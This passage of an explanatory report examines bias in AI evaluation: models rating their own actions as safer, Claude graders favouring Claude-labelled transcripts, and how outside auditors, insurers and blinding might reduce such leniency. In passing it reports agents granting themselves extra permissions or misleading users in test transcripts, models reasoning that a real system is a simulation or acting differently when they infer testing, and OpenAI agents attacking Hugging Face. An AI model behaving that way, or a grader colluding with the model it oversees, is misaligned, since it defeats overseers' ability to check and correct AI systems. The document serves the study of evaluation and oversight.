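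A safety system may ask an agent whether the step it has just taken was dangerous. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025) compared how a model rates an action it has just taken with how it rates the same action in isolation. The abstract describes 10 models and 4,500 samples, covering ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer use.

The clearest result comes from 65 high-risk scenarios, such as clicking a link in a scam email. Models rated the harm of these actions at an average of 82 out of 100 in isolation, and 61 when the actions appeared to be their own. The abstract describes this as 20% less risky, but the drop from 82 to 61 is closer to 25%.

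In these scenarios the models hadn't produced the actions they rated, so they can't have been responding to their own style. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* notes that a model may have inferred that the action wasn't its own, which would probably weaken the effect. The models also gave their ratings without reasoning first, and the scenarios were simple.

The results for written answers are less consistent. Models raised the correctness rating of their own answers to open questions in 34% of cases, lowered it in 16% and left it unchanged in half. For essays on ethical dilemmas, the paper's text reports lower harm ratings in a quarter to a third of cases, but its summary table gives 48% to 57%. Its ranking of individual models shows seven of the ten as self-critical, which also doesn't fit the headline finding unless there is a sign error. The computer-use result is therefore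 safer to rely on.

In a 2026 follow-up on models that monitor themselves, Khullar and colleagues found that the effect persisted in reasoning models.

### What Anthropic's checks on its graders found

Anthropic has published tests of whether Claude is too lenient when it grades Claude models. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company describes the concern as intentional or accidental collusion between the grader and the model it grades. The test uses transcripts in which an agent sometimes misbehaves, for example by giving itself extra permissions or misleading a user. The grader is told that either Claude or another company's model produced the transcript, then scores it for safety.

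Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts with Claude's name on them, especially when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points out of 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. An early version of Mythos Preview showed a bias of less than 0.1 points, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

Anthropic reports in the September 2026 card that Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show the bias clearly, though the effect is small, at 0.1 points out of 10. The July card for Claude Opus 5 covered Anthropic's other alignment tests but had no section on the test for this bias.

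An average bias of 0.1 points may be harmless, depending on how it is distributed. A grader could reach that average by adding 0.1 points to every transcript's safety score or by adding 5 points to one in fifty. The second grader would be much more dangerous, because it might raise the scores of the rare transcripts that a safety team needs to see. Running thousands of investigations wouldn't help, because a larger sample averages out random errors but not a bias that all the gradings share.

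Some of the difference between labels could also be reasonable. Suppose an ambiguous transcript is three times as likely to come from an agent that is cheating as from one that isn't. If Claude cheats on 2% of tasks and the rival on 10%, the chance that the transcript shows cheating is about 6% for Claude and 25% for the rival. A fair grader with this information would give the label a little weight, though there is less justification for doing so when the misbehaviour is plain.

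Anthropic used a small model from its own Haiku class to write the transcripts, so the graders wouldn't be judging their own work. This isolates the effect of the label but means the test can't detect a preference for familiar text. If the transcripts read like Claude's even under a rival's name, the test may understate the effect of the label. The test also doesn't cover the case in *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, where the model rates something it appears to have just done.

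A developer can also compare its own grader with a rival's. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to regrade 250 prompts for a study of political even-handedness. The two graders' results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a response that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders were applying different standards of even-handedness, which could easily be mistaken for a grader favouring its own company's models.

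Anthropic also asks Claude to check its safety reports for omissions. For the September card, Claude Mythos 5 compared a near-final draft with the company's internal discussions. It called the draft accurate and "unusually candid", but said the draft left out some gaps in the tests that Anthropic knew about and mentioned two incidents only in aggregate. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and explained that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two incidents.

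The model's criticisms of Anthropic are more useful than its praise. Lehr and colleagues found that models favour the company behind their assigned identity as well as the model itself, so a Claude model's approval of Anthropic's honesty is weak evidence. But staff can verify a list of specific omissions. The list also shows that a model from the same company can notice selective reporting when it has access to records that outside readers don't have.

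### Is the likeness to human bias more than behavioural?

The usual explanation for why people excuse themselves is that they want to feel honest or look good. A language model may have no self-image to protect, and Lehr and colleagues say their results don't imply sentience or a human sense of self. They still call the pattern self-love, which is a stronger term than their experiments require.

Ordinary training could produce much of the same behaviour. People write warmly about themselves and their own groups, and a model trained on their writing may learn to connect "me" with "good". Companies also train their assistants to present themselves as helpful and safe. Either could explain why models favour whatever name their instructions give them, including an invented one.

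Leniency towards an action the model has just taken may have another cause. A language model continues a conversation in a way that fits what came before. If the assistant has clicked a link, the most consistent continuation is one in which it thought the link was fine. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* similarly suggests that training models to behave as coherent agents distorts their self-evaluations. Unlike Valdesolo and DeSteno's participants, who had chosen the easy task and had something to excuse, the model had not chosen to click the link. The experimenters had put the click into its conversation.

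Thinking for longer also seems to affect models and people differently. The load experiments on people weakly suggest that deliberation makes them more lenient, whereas extra reasoning reduced bias in two of the studies of models, though the follow-up on self-monitoring found that the bias persisted. The human evidence is too weak to prove that the causes differ, but the contrast makes it risky to assume that what works on human reviewers will work on model graders.

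AI models may resemble people most in their motivated reasoning. Anthropic scores its models on how often they reach conclusions that suit the current task and change when the task does, such as deciding that a real system is only a simulation. By that measure, Mythos 5.1 did this less than Mythos 5 and about as much as Opus 5. A model could reason this way without wanting anything in the human sense, because training that rewards finished tasks may also reward the reasoning that lets a model finish them. However, Claude models did much of the scoring, so any tendency to excuse Claude's reasoning would lower the measured rate.

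Whatever the cause of self-preference, developers can control what an AI grader is told, while a human grader can't forget who employs her. They can limit the information it gets about the model being judged, or even tell it that it is another company's model. Lehr and colleagues reversed most of GPT-4o's preferences by changing a single line of its instructions.

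## Are outside evaluators free of the bias?

A developer's own staff can't forget who employs them, so the developer could bring in outsiders who didn't build the model and have no shares in the company. But outsiders also work for somebody, and experiments suggest that people start to favour a side soon after they begin working for it.

### Professional auditors

Companies usually pay the accounting firms that audit them, so auditors have much the same conflict of interest as a paid tester of AI models. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. One concerned when to record revenue, and another how to treat research costs. Half were told that they were the company's external auditor, and the other half that they were working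 for an investor considering investing in the company. All of them judged whether the company's accounts complied with the rules.

The company's auditors approved the accounts 29% of the time, and the investor's auditors 21%. Whether accounts comply shouldn't depend on who is asking, so at least one group was biased. The experiment can't show which one, because the cases had no agreed answer. The eight-point gap has a standard error of about four points, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about 15 points.

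The auditors also worked out what the correct figures should be. Those working for the company arrived at slightly more favourable ones, but the difference wasn't significant. (The published test statistic and p-value for this comparison don't match, probably because of a misprint.)

Real audits may produce a larger bias than the study found. The auditors in the study had no real client to please and didn't have to justify their answers. They had also signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse. They rejected nearly three quarters of the accounts, whereas auditors in practice approve the vast majority.

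The auditors' answers didn't depend on their experience, or on whether they worked out their own figure before or after judging the client's. Outside reviewers of AI safety reports often start from the developer's argument, as METR did with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. The auditors' results give little reason to think that having reviewers form their own view first would be enough to make them neutral.

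### What people believe in private

A hired expert may exaggerate in public while privately knowing better. To test this, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people who weren't professional auditors and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients on the price, then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if this estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

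The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimate by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million. The influence they acknowledged accounts for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between their valuations.

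Some agents received a flat fee, some were paid according to the sale price, and some could hope for more business from their client. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private estimates. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so the standard error for comparing the gap under two pay schemes was about $4 million. Pay could have had a substantial effect that the experiment was too small to reveal.

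A third experiment gives better evidence that people can become partisan without being paid for results. The sellers' agents valued the company at $5.2 million more than the buyers' agents did, even though every agent received the same flat fee. Agents who never met their clients showed less bias than the others ($1.4 million compared with $3.5 million), but the difference was not statistically significant.

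The agents had just advised their clients, so some may have given a similar figure to be consistent, and $3 is a weak incentive to reconsider. But they seem to have believed their estimates. In the third experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) propose moral seduction theory to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

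### Taking a side in a lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues found a similar bias in people negotiating a legal settlement. One participant played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and predicted what a real judge had awarded. Accurate predictions earned a reward. In the early experiments, the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as the defendants' (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, *Creating Convergence*, 1997).

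In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues told some participants which side they were on before they read the evidence, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. The gap was smaller in the second group. According to Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the idea behind the design is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, similarly conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

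People can correct some of this bias if they have to look for evidence against themselves. In *Creating Convergence*, 49 pairs of business students negotiated the same case. The two sides' predictions differed by an average of $21,783 in the ordinary condition, but by $4,676 when both sides had first listed the weaknesses in their own case. The second figure has a standard error of about $6,000, so some bias may have remained. In earlier work, telling people about the bias hadn't helped. Babcock and colleagues report that people who knew about it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves, which resembles the bias blind spot.

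The bias can develop quickly. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2019) randomly assigned law students roles in a mock Supreme Court hearing of an insider trading case. Afterwards, over half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. Students who had played judges were in between. Most students had known their role for 40 minutes or less, and those who had known it for five days were about equally biased.

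Spamann asked for these predictions anonymously after the argument, when the students no longer had any reason to favour their side. He therefore prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". His students may have found their own arguments convincing simply because they had spent half an hour thinking of them. An AI evaluator who takes no fee could be biased in the same way if she spends weeks working through a developer's case for safety.

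The auditors are probably a better guide than the law students, because their job was closer to an AI evaluator's. Evaluators are supposed to be neutral, while advocates have to argue one side. The gap between the auditors' judgements was much smaller than the gap between the law students', although the two studies used different measures.

### Who controls an AI evaluation?

An outside evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who gives it access, who decides what it can publish and who can end the arrangement. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. The terms of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded several subjects, but METR still published a less flattering account of the agents' motives than the one in OpenAI's technical report.

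*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for describing such arrangements. It distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design (what counts as harm, which tests to use and how to score them) from authority over its infrastructure (the computing power, data, funding and model access that the tests need). The framework also covers the terms on which the evaluator gets these resources, whether the resources are good enough for the purpose, and whether the evaluator can choose its targets, publish freely and repeat its tests.

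They applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects, five of which appear below.

| Evaluation | Did African researchers design it? | Did they control what it ran on? | Their independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual test by national AI safety institutes | No | No | None |
| Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Partly | No | Minimal |
| Uhura, a test in African languages | Yes | No, it used companies' models and OpenAI credits | Partial |
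| Lelapa AI's tests of its language model | Yes | Partly, with Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study | Yes | Yes, with a foundation grant | High |

Across the 12 projects, evaluators who controlled only the design were at most partially independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The finding still helps readers of evaluation reports, since a list of participating institutes doesn't show who could have checked the result.

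In the 2025 test of AI agents, for example, staff at Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The institute leading the exercise supplied the scoring methods and, according to the reports, also ran those tasks. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. Lack of money doesn't fully explain this division of work, because there is no record of Canada's institute running models in the exercises either, though Canada may have preferred its role.

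An autonomous evaluator can still be biased, however. The framework also covers evaluators that test their own models, as Lelapa did. A large AI company that runs its own tests in its own data centres can choose its targets, publish what it likes and repeat the tests whenever it wants, so it could do very well on these criteria while still judging its own models leniently. Adan and colleagues note that when the evaluator is a separate organisation, it must also be independent of the model's developer.

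#### Choosing and paying the evaluator

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises plans for governments to license private organisations to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one of these verifiers. A pilot scheme in Connecticut allows the state to approve up to five of them, and certification would help a company defend itself in court. Supporters argue that private verifiers know the technology better than government agencies do and that competition will improve their standards.

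An AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier that wants more business has a reason to be lenient, so competition may reward low standards. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money when judging how dangerous a company's models were.

The choice of verifier can distort results even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 24% of a set of difficult requests, and five verifiers report rates that vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, only because some are stricter than others. A developer that knows the verifiers' records and hires the least strict one will get a reported rate of about 18% on average. In the cross-rating model, this difference is entirely due to severity, and L is zero.

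Having someone else pay the evaluator would therefore leave part of the problem if the developer still chose the evaluator. Moore and colleagues' findings on flat-fee agents also suggest that a verifier may start to favour its client even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

#### Access, publication and ending the arrangement

Many evaluators receive access or credits instead of a fee. The Uhura researchers used free credits from OpenAI to test models including OpenAI's, and several of them were affiliated with a model provider. None of the 12 African projects had documented access to an unreleased version of a company's model or to the inner workings of a proprietary one, so their results could not affect a company's decision to release a model.

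An evaluator that needs access to next year's model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on industry resources feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose future access. The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone to create this pressure. It is also hard to detect, because an evaluator that avoids an awkward question may describe the choice as a matter of priorities.

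A developer's control over what an evaluator publishes is easier to see if the evaluator discloses the terms. For example, readers could compare the two versions of METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. They can't do that when a contract requires the developer's approval and the evaluator publishes only the approved version.

Adan and colleagues also compared the African projects with AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and that they be free to choose their methods and present their results. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented meeting all the minimum conditions. Adan and colleagues think few academic evaluations anywhere would. Failing the standard is therefore weak evidence that a particular evaluator was biased.

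### Could outsiders exaggerate harm?

An outside evaluator may have reasons to find danger. A frightening result attracts attention, and an organisation that depends on donors worried about AI may find it harder to raise money after several reassuring reports. Adan and colleagues treat foundation grants as resources the evaluator controls, because the foundation can't withdraw them at will during the funded period. That seems fair for a single project, but the evaluator will soon need another grant.

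An outside evaluator who sees her job as catching a developer out could overstate harm just as sincerely as an employee understates it. Sherman and Strang's two-tailed test in criminology allows for this possibility, and the experiments on roles provide some evidence for it. The buyers' agents in Moore and colleagues' studies had a client who would gain from a low valuation, and their private estimates were at least as far from the professors' figure as the sellers' agents' were. Babcock and colleagues also cite a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities. Students at each university counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own students did.

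Outsiders can also be selective about evidence. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers' own evaluations can't ensure safety, citing documented harms from 2017 to 2026. In one case, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Such cases show that dangerous behaviour got past whatever testing the companies did, but not how many other harms internal testers prevented. Some are also allegations from lawsuits. The paper's claim that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" is therefore stronger than its evidence, though outside evaluation may still be a good idea.

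METR's record is some evidence against a general bias towards alarm. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, though a more worrying one would have attracted more attention. METR has also called for longer outside investigations of incidents. This recommendation could be self-interested, since it would give organisations like METR more work, but it could also be correct. A handful of reports can't show whether METR leans one way on average. METR also needs developers to keep giving it access, which could offset any interest in finding danger.

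Cross-rating can't detect an outsider who exaggerates harm equally in every model, because the exaggeration cancels out when the models' ratings are compared. To detect it, researchers would need a neutral judge or facts they could check. They could also test whether evaluators funded by safety-minded donors rate the same transcripts more harshly than those paid by developers. A gap would show that at least one group was wrong, but not which one.

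### When is an insider more accurate?

Some questions, such as whose agents attacked Hugging Face, are much easier to answer from inside the developer. A developer can examine how it trained a model, run the same test on earlier versions and spend months on an odd result. Investigators from METR and Redwood had only six days at OpenAI.

Insiders have blind spots as well. Williams and Scurrell point out that internal testers are mostly adults with technical backgrounds, who may not foresee how a child or a confused elderly person would understand an answer. Expertise in child development could help more than detailed knowledge of the model. But an outside evaluator that hires the same kind of engineers as the developer will probably miss the same things.

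A biased insider can still be more accurate than an unbiased outsider with poor access. Suppose an insider underestimates her model's harm rate by 6 points on average, and her estimates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The outsider has no bias, but his estimates have a standard deviation of 8 points because he has less time and information. Their typical errors, measured by the square root of the average squared error, are:

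insider: √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7 points

outsider: √(0² + 8²) = 8 points

The insider's estimate is therefore closer to the truth on average. Averaging the estimates of four independent outsiders would reduce their typical error to 4 points. Averaging four insiders' estimates wouldn't help much if they all had the same 6-point bias.

But a smaller average error doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. If errors follow a bell curve and the developer's limit is a harm rate of 25%, the insider's estimate for a model with a true rate of 27% will wrongly fall below the limit about 91% of the time, compared with about 40% for the single outsider's. The insider does better when the model is clearly safe. At a true rate of 15%, the insider will almost never raise a false alarm, while the outsider will do so about 11% of the time.

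Bias can even make someone more accurate if it offsets another error. Spamann points out that his law students' bias towards one side could correct a mistaken belief that the other side would win. An AI developer's leniency could likewise offset the error in a test that overstates harm, such as OpenAI's jailbreak test, where the automated grader marked Claude down for safe answers.

A developer's own judgement deserves more weight when it depends on records only the developer has, when it concerns a fact that others could later check, or when it goes against the developer's interest. OpenAI's conclusion that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face met all three conditions. Its claim about its product safeguards also depended on inside knowledge, but that claim favoured the company.

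## What reduces the bias?

Most remedies address only one part of the problem. If graders don't know whose model they are judging, the lab can still leave its worst test result out of the report. Publishing every test prevents that omission, but the lab can still grade them all leniently. Neither remedy helps much if evaluators earn more by judging inaccurately.

### Fixing the tests and the threshold in advance

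A developer that commits beforehand to its tests, grading rules and threshold has less room to pick a flattering result. The best evidence that this works comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials that a US government institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome publicly in advance, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later.

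Because the government paid for these trials, a sales motive can't explain the earlier successes. Registration probably doesn't explain the whole fall in successes either, because standard treatment for heart disease had improved by 2000, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

Researchers also depart from their own plans. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against what the researchers had said they would measure. In 58 trials, the researchers dropped planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. A developer's advance plan therefore does little to reduce bias unless somebody outside the company compares it with the system card.

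The freedom to choose among tests can matter more than any leniency in grading them. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 27% of the time, the limit is 25%, and test results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A single test chosen in advance will wrongly clear the model about 25% of the time. If the developer runs four such tests and reports the best result, that result will clear the model about 69% of the time.

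For an AI model, the plan would have to cover how hard the testers will try to draw out bad behaviour and what happens if the model fails. A developer may have good reason not to publish its prompts beforehand, because they could end up in training data, but it could leave a dated copy with an outsider. It should still be free to add tests it hadn't thought of, such as a test for sycophancy in OpenAI's case, provided the report labels them as additions.

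#### Tests made by outsiders

Makers' own tests of school programmes show effects about twice as large as independent tests do, so having someone else choose the test should remove much of the developer effect. An outsider's test can still favour a developer who has seen it. Epoch AI, a research group, acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for most of its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch kept a separate set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see, and this is probably the best available fix. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, but the same arrangement could be used for a test of harm.

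#### Publishing everything

Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of 74 trials. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and the companies published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. The published effects were on average 32% larger than those in the FDA's records.

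Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials only because drug companies had to report each trial to the regulator, whether or not they published it. Nobody outside an AI company has a list of the safety tests it has started, so outsiders can't tell how many are missing from its system card. Requiring developers to file such a list would be a small burden on them, and most of the list could stay confidential.

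### Hiding whose model it is

Graders who don't know whose model produced a transcript can't be lenient because of who made it. Some medical trials are a good test of this idea because they used both blinded and unblinded assessors on the same patients. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2013) pooled 16 such trials. Assessors who knew which patients had received the new treatment estimated an effect 68% larger than blinded assessors did, though with only 16 trials the true figure could be far from that.

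A larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020), compared blinded with unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses and found no average difference in estimated effects. Its comparison is weaker because the trials differed in many other ways, whereas in Hróbjartsson's sample only the assessors differed. Still, the finding suggests that the benefit of blinding depends heavily on what the assessors are judging and what they hope to find.

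Blinding graders of AI transcripts is harder, because models have recognisable styles. If graders identify their own model's transcripts as their own with probability q, and mistake a rival's for their own with probability r, blinding reduces the leniency in their comparison from L to

L(q − r)

If a lab has an L of 6 points and its graders guess correctly three times out of four, it will still show 3 points of leniency (6 × (0.75 − 0.25)). Labs could estimate q and r by asking the graders to guess after they finish, which would take a few seconds per transcript.

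Blinding has practical problems too. A safety assessment often covers only one new model, so the graders know whose it is. To blind them, the lab would have to mix in transcripts from rivals' models or its own older ones. Blinding can also deprive graders of useful facts, such as whether an agent's tools were simulated. The lab can solve this by giving graders the same background for every transcript.

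Blinding covers only the grading. The executives who decide whether to release the model know perfectly well who built it.

Cross-rating between laboratories estimates each lab's leniency toward its own models so that readers can subtract it, and nobody has to hide anything. It might also make graders more careful, because they would know that a competitor was grading the same transcripts. It still wouldn't reveal a harm that both labs overlook.

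### Considering the opposite conclusion

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies with conflicting results. People normally find more flaws in the study that contradicts their view. Telling participants to be as objective as possible didn't change this. Most of the bias disappeared when the researchers asked them whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

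An engineer who doubts an alarming test could likewise ask herself whether she would have noticed that the simulated user was unrealistic if the model had behaved well. Babcock's business students also became less biased after listing the weaknesses in their own case, but they did this only once, for a dispute that ended that day.

Listing weaknesses doesn't reliably reduce the bias. The law students in Spamann's study stayed biased despite an attempt to correct them. People can also list weaknesses they have already decided to dismiss. The remedy would probably work better if a colleague who gains nothing from the release listed the weaknesses and the developer had to answer each one in writing.

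General warnings didn't help in Babcock's experiments. Extra time could even make a safety team more lenient, if people need time to think of excuses. Unlike extra time, a specific question changes what people think about.

### Disclosing the conflict of interest

Evaluators can also disclose who pays them and let readers adjust for possible bias. Disclosure takes little effort and is hard to object to, but it made advice worse in at least one well-known experiment.

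Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in jars seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could look more closely, suggested a figure. Advisers who earned more when the estimators' guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the experimenters had disclosed it. The estimators discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

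The experimenters proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect readers to discount their advice, or because they feel that exaggerating is acceptable once readers have been warned about the conflict of interest. In the second case, advisers would be excusing themselves by making it the reader's job to be careful.

Later experiments found that the effect of disclosure depends on the circumstances. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. This pressure matters much less to someone reading a system card at home than to a patient in a doctor's office. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose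 a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and they gave better advice. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can also reduce bias if it reminds advisers that their profession puts the client first.

Disclosure may help most when evaluators can turn down the funding they would have to disclose. A developer can't give up its interest in its own model, and an evaluator that needs access can't easily give up its relationship with the developer. Readers should still know about both, but if a report only states who paid whom, they have to guess how much to discount its findings.

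### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on changing an outside assessor's incentives comes from *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories with high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor.

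The old system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. This strongly suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

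Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised. This covered the average cost of the work with a small margin.
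- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never competed for the same audits.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

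Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges re-measure pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This gave them an accurate reading to compare with each report.

Under the old rules, 29% of the readings were false reports that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of the invented figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to file a false report of compliance, a fall of about 80%, to roughly 6%. Their pollution readings were also 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those taken under the old rules.

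About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured emissions themselves and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants improved most. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under each, so the new rules didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors. The same firms reported more truthfully at some factories than at others, depending on who had sent them and who would check their work.

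#### Which part worked?

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that tying pay to accuracy helped on its own, since reporting improved further when they introduced it in the second year. But they didn't randomise that change, and auditors might have become more careful in the second year anyway.

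The parts may also depend on one another. A higher fee achieves little if a factory can bribe the auditor and nobody checks. Re-checks are less effective when the factory chooses the auditor, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. If this reasoning is right, a government that copied only the cheapest part might get far less than a quarter of the benefit.

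The evidence on payment alone is weaker. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the idea that payment matters, but the two agencies could also have differed in other ways.

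#### Does this apply to AI?

Gujarat's auditors mostly knew when they were reporting falsely, since writing down a figure just below the limit without taking a measurement is deliberate. The experiment therefore shows that money and re-checks reduce deliberate false reporting, but it is weaker evidence that they would correct an evaluator who sincerely thinks an ambiguous transcript is harmless. The agents who valued a company in Moore and colleagues' study could earn a bonus for accuracy, and their valuations were still millions of dollars out in their clients' favour. However, they got no feedback, while Gujarat's auditors saw how their first-year readings compared with the re-checks before their pay depended on accuracy.

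A re-check also needs something to check against. One person's measurement of the sulphur dioxide from a chimney can be checked against another's, but two evaluators can disagree about whether an answer was harmful without either being wrong. Re-checks should work well for questions like whether the tests took place, whether the published rates match the records, and whether another team can get harmful answers out of the model with the same effort.

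Factories in Gujarat knew the dates of both the old and new audits beforehand, so they could run their filters on those days. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because some models behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them.

### What AI rules and proposals would change

Few current schemes for AI auditing change who chooses and pays the assessor. They mostly concentrate on qualifications, access and declarations of interest.

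#### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They regard level 1 as the best of current practice and want it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They recommend that the most advanced companies soon adopt level 2, which requires more non-public information, relies less on what the company says and covers the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

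These levels mostly address inaccuracy and selection, since an auditor who sees everything can notice what a developer left out. But an auditor with excellent access could still be lenient. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. They leave payment, one of the main things the Gujarat experiment changed, for further study, but call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

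#### Compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay's plan to replace hired verifiers with insurers is the proposal that comes closest to paying assessors for accuracy. The developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premiums, but an insurer that was too lenient would eventually lose money on claims.

Insurers that underestimate the risk of a rare disaster may discover their mistake too late. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, an insurer that ignores the risk will collect premiums for a century on average before the first claim. If the policy covers $1 billion of a $50 billion disaster, the insurer bears only 2% of the loss. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms. Insurers also may not want the business. Brundage and colleagues mention that some insurers have asked governments to settle whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies.

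#### The EU code of practice

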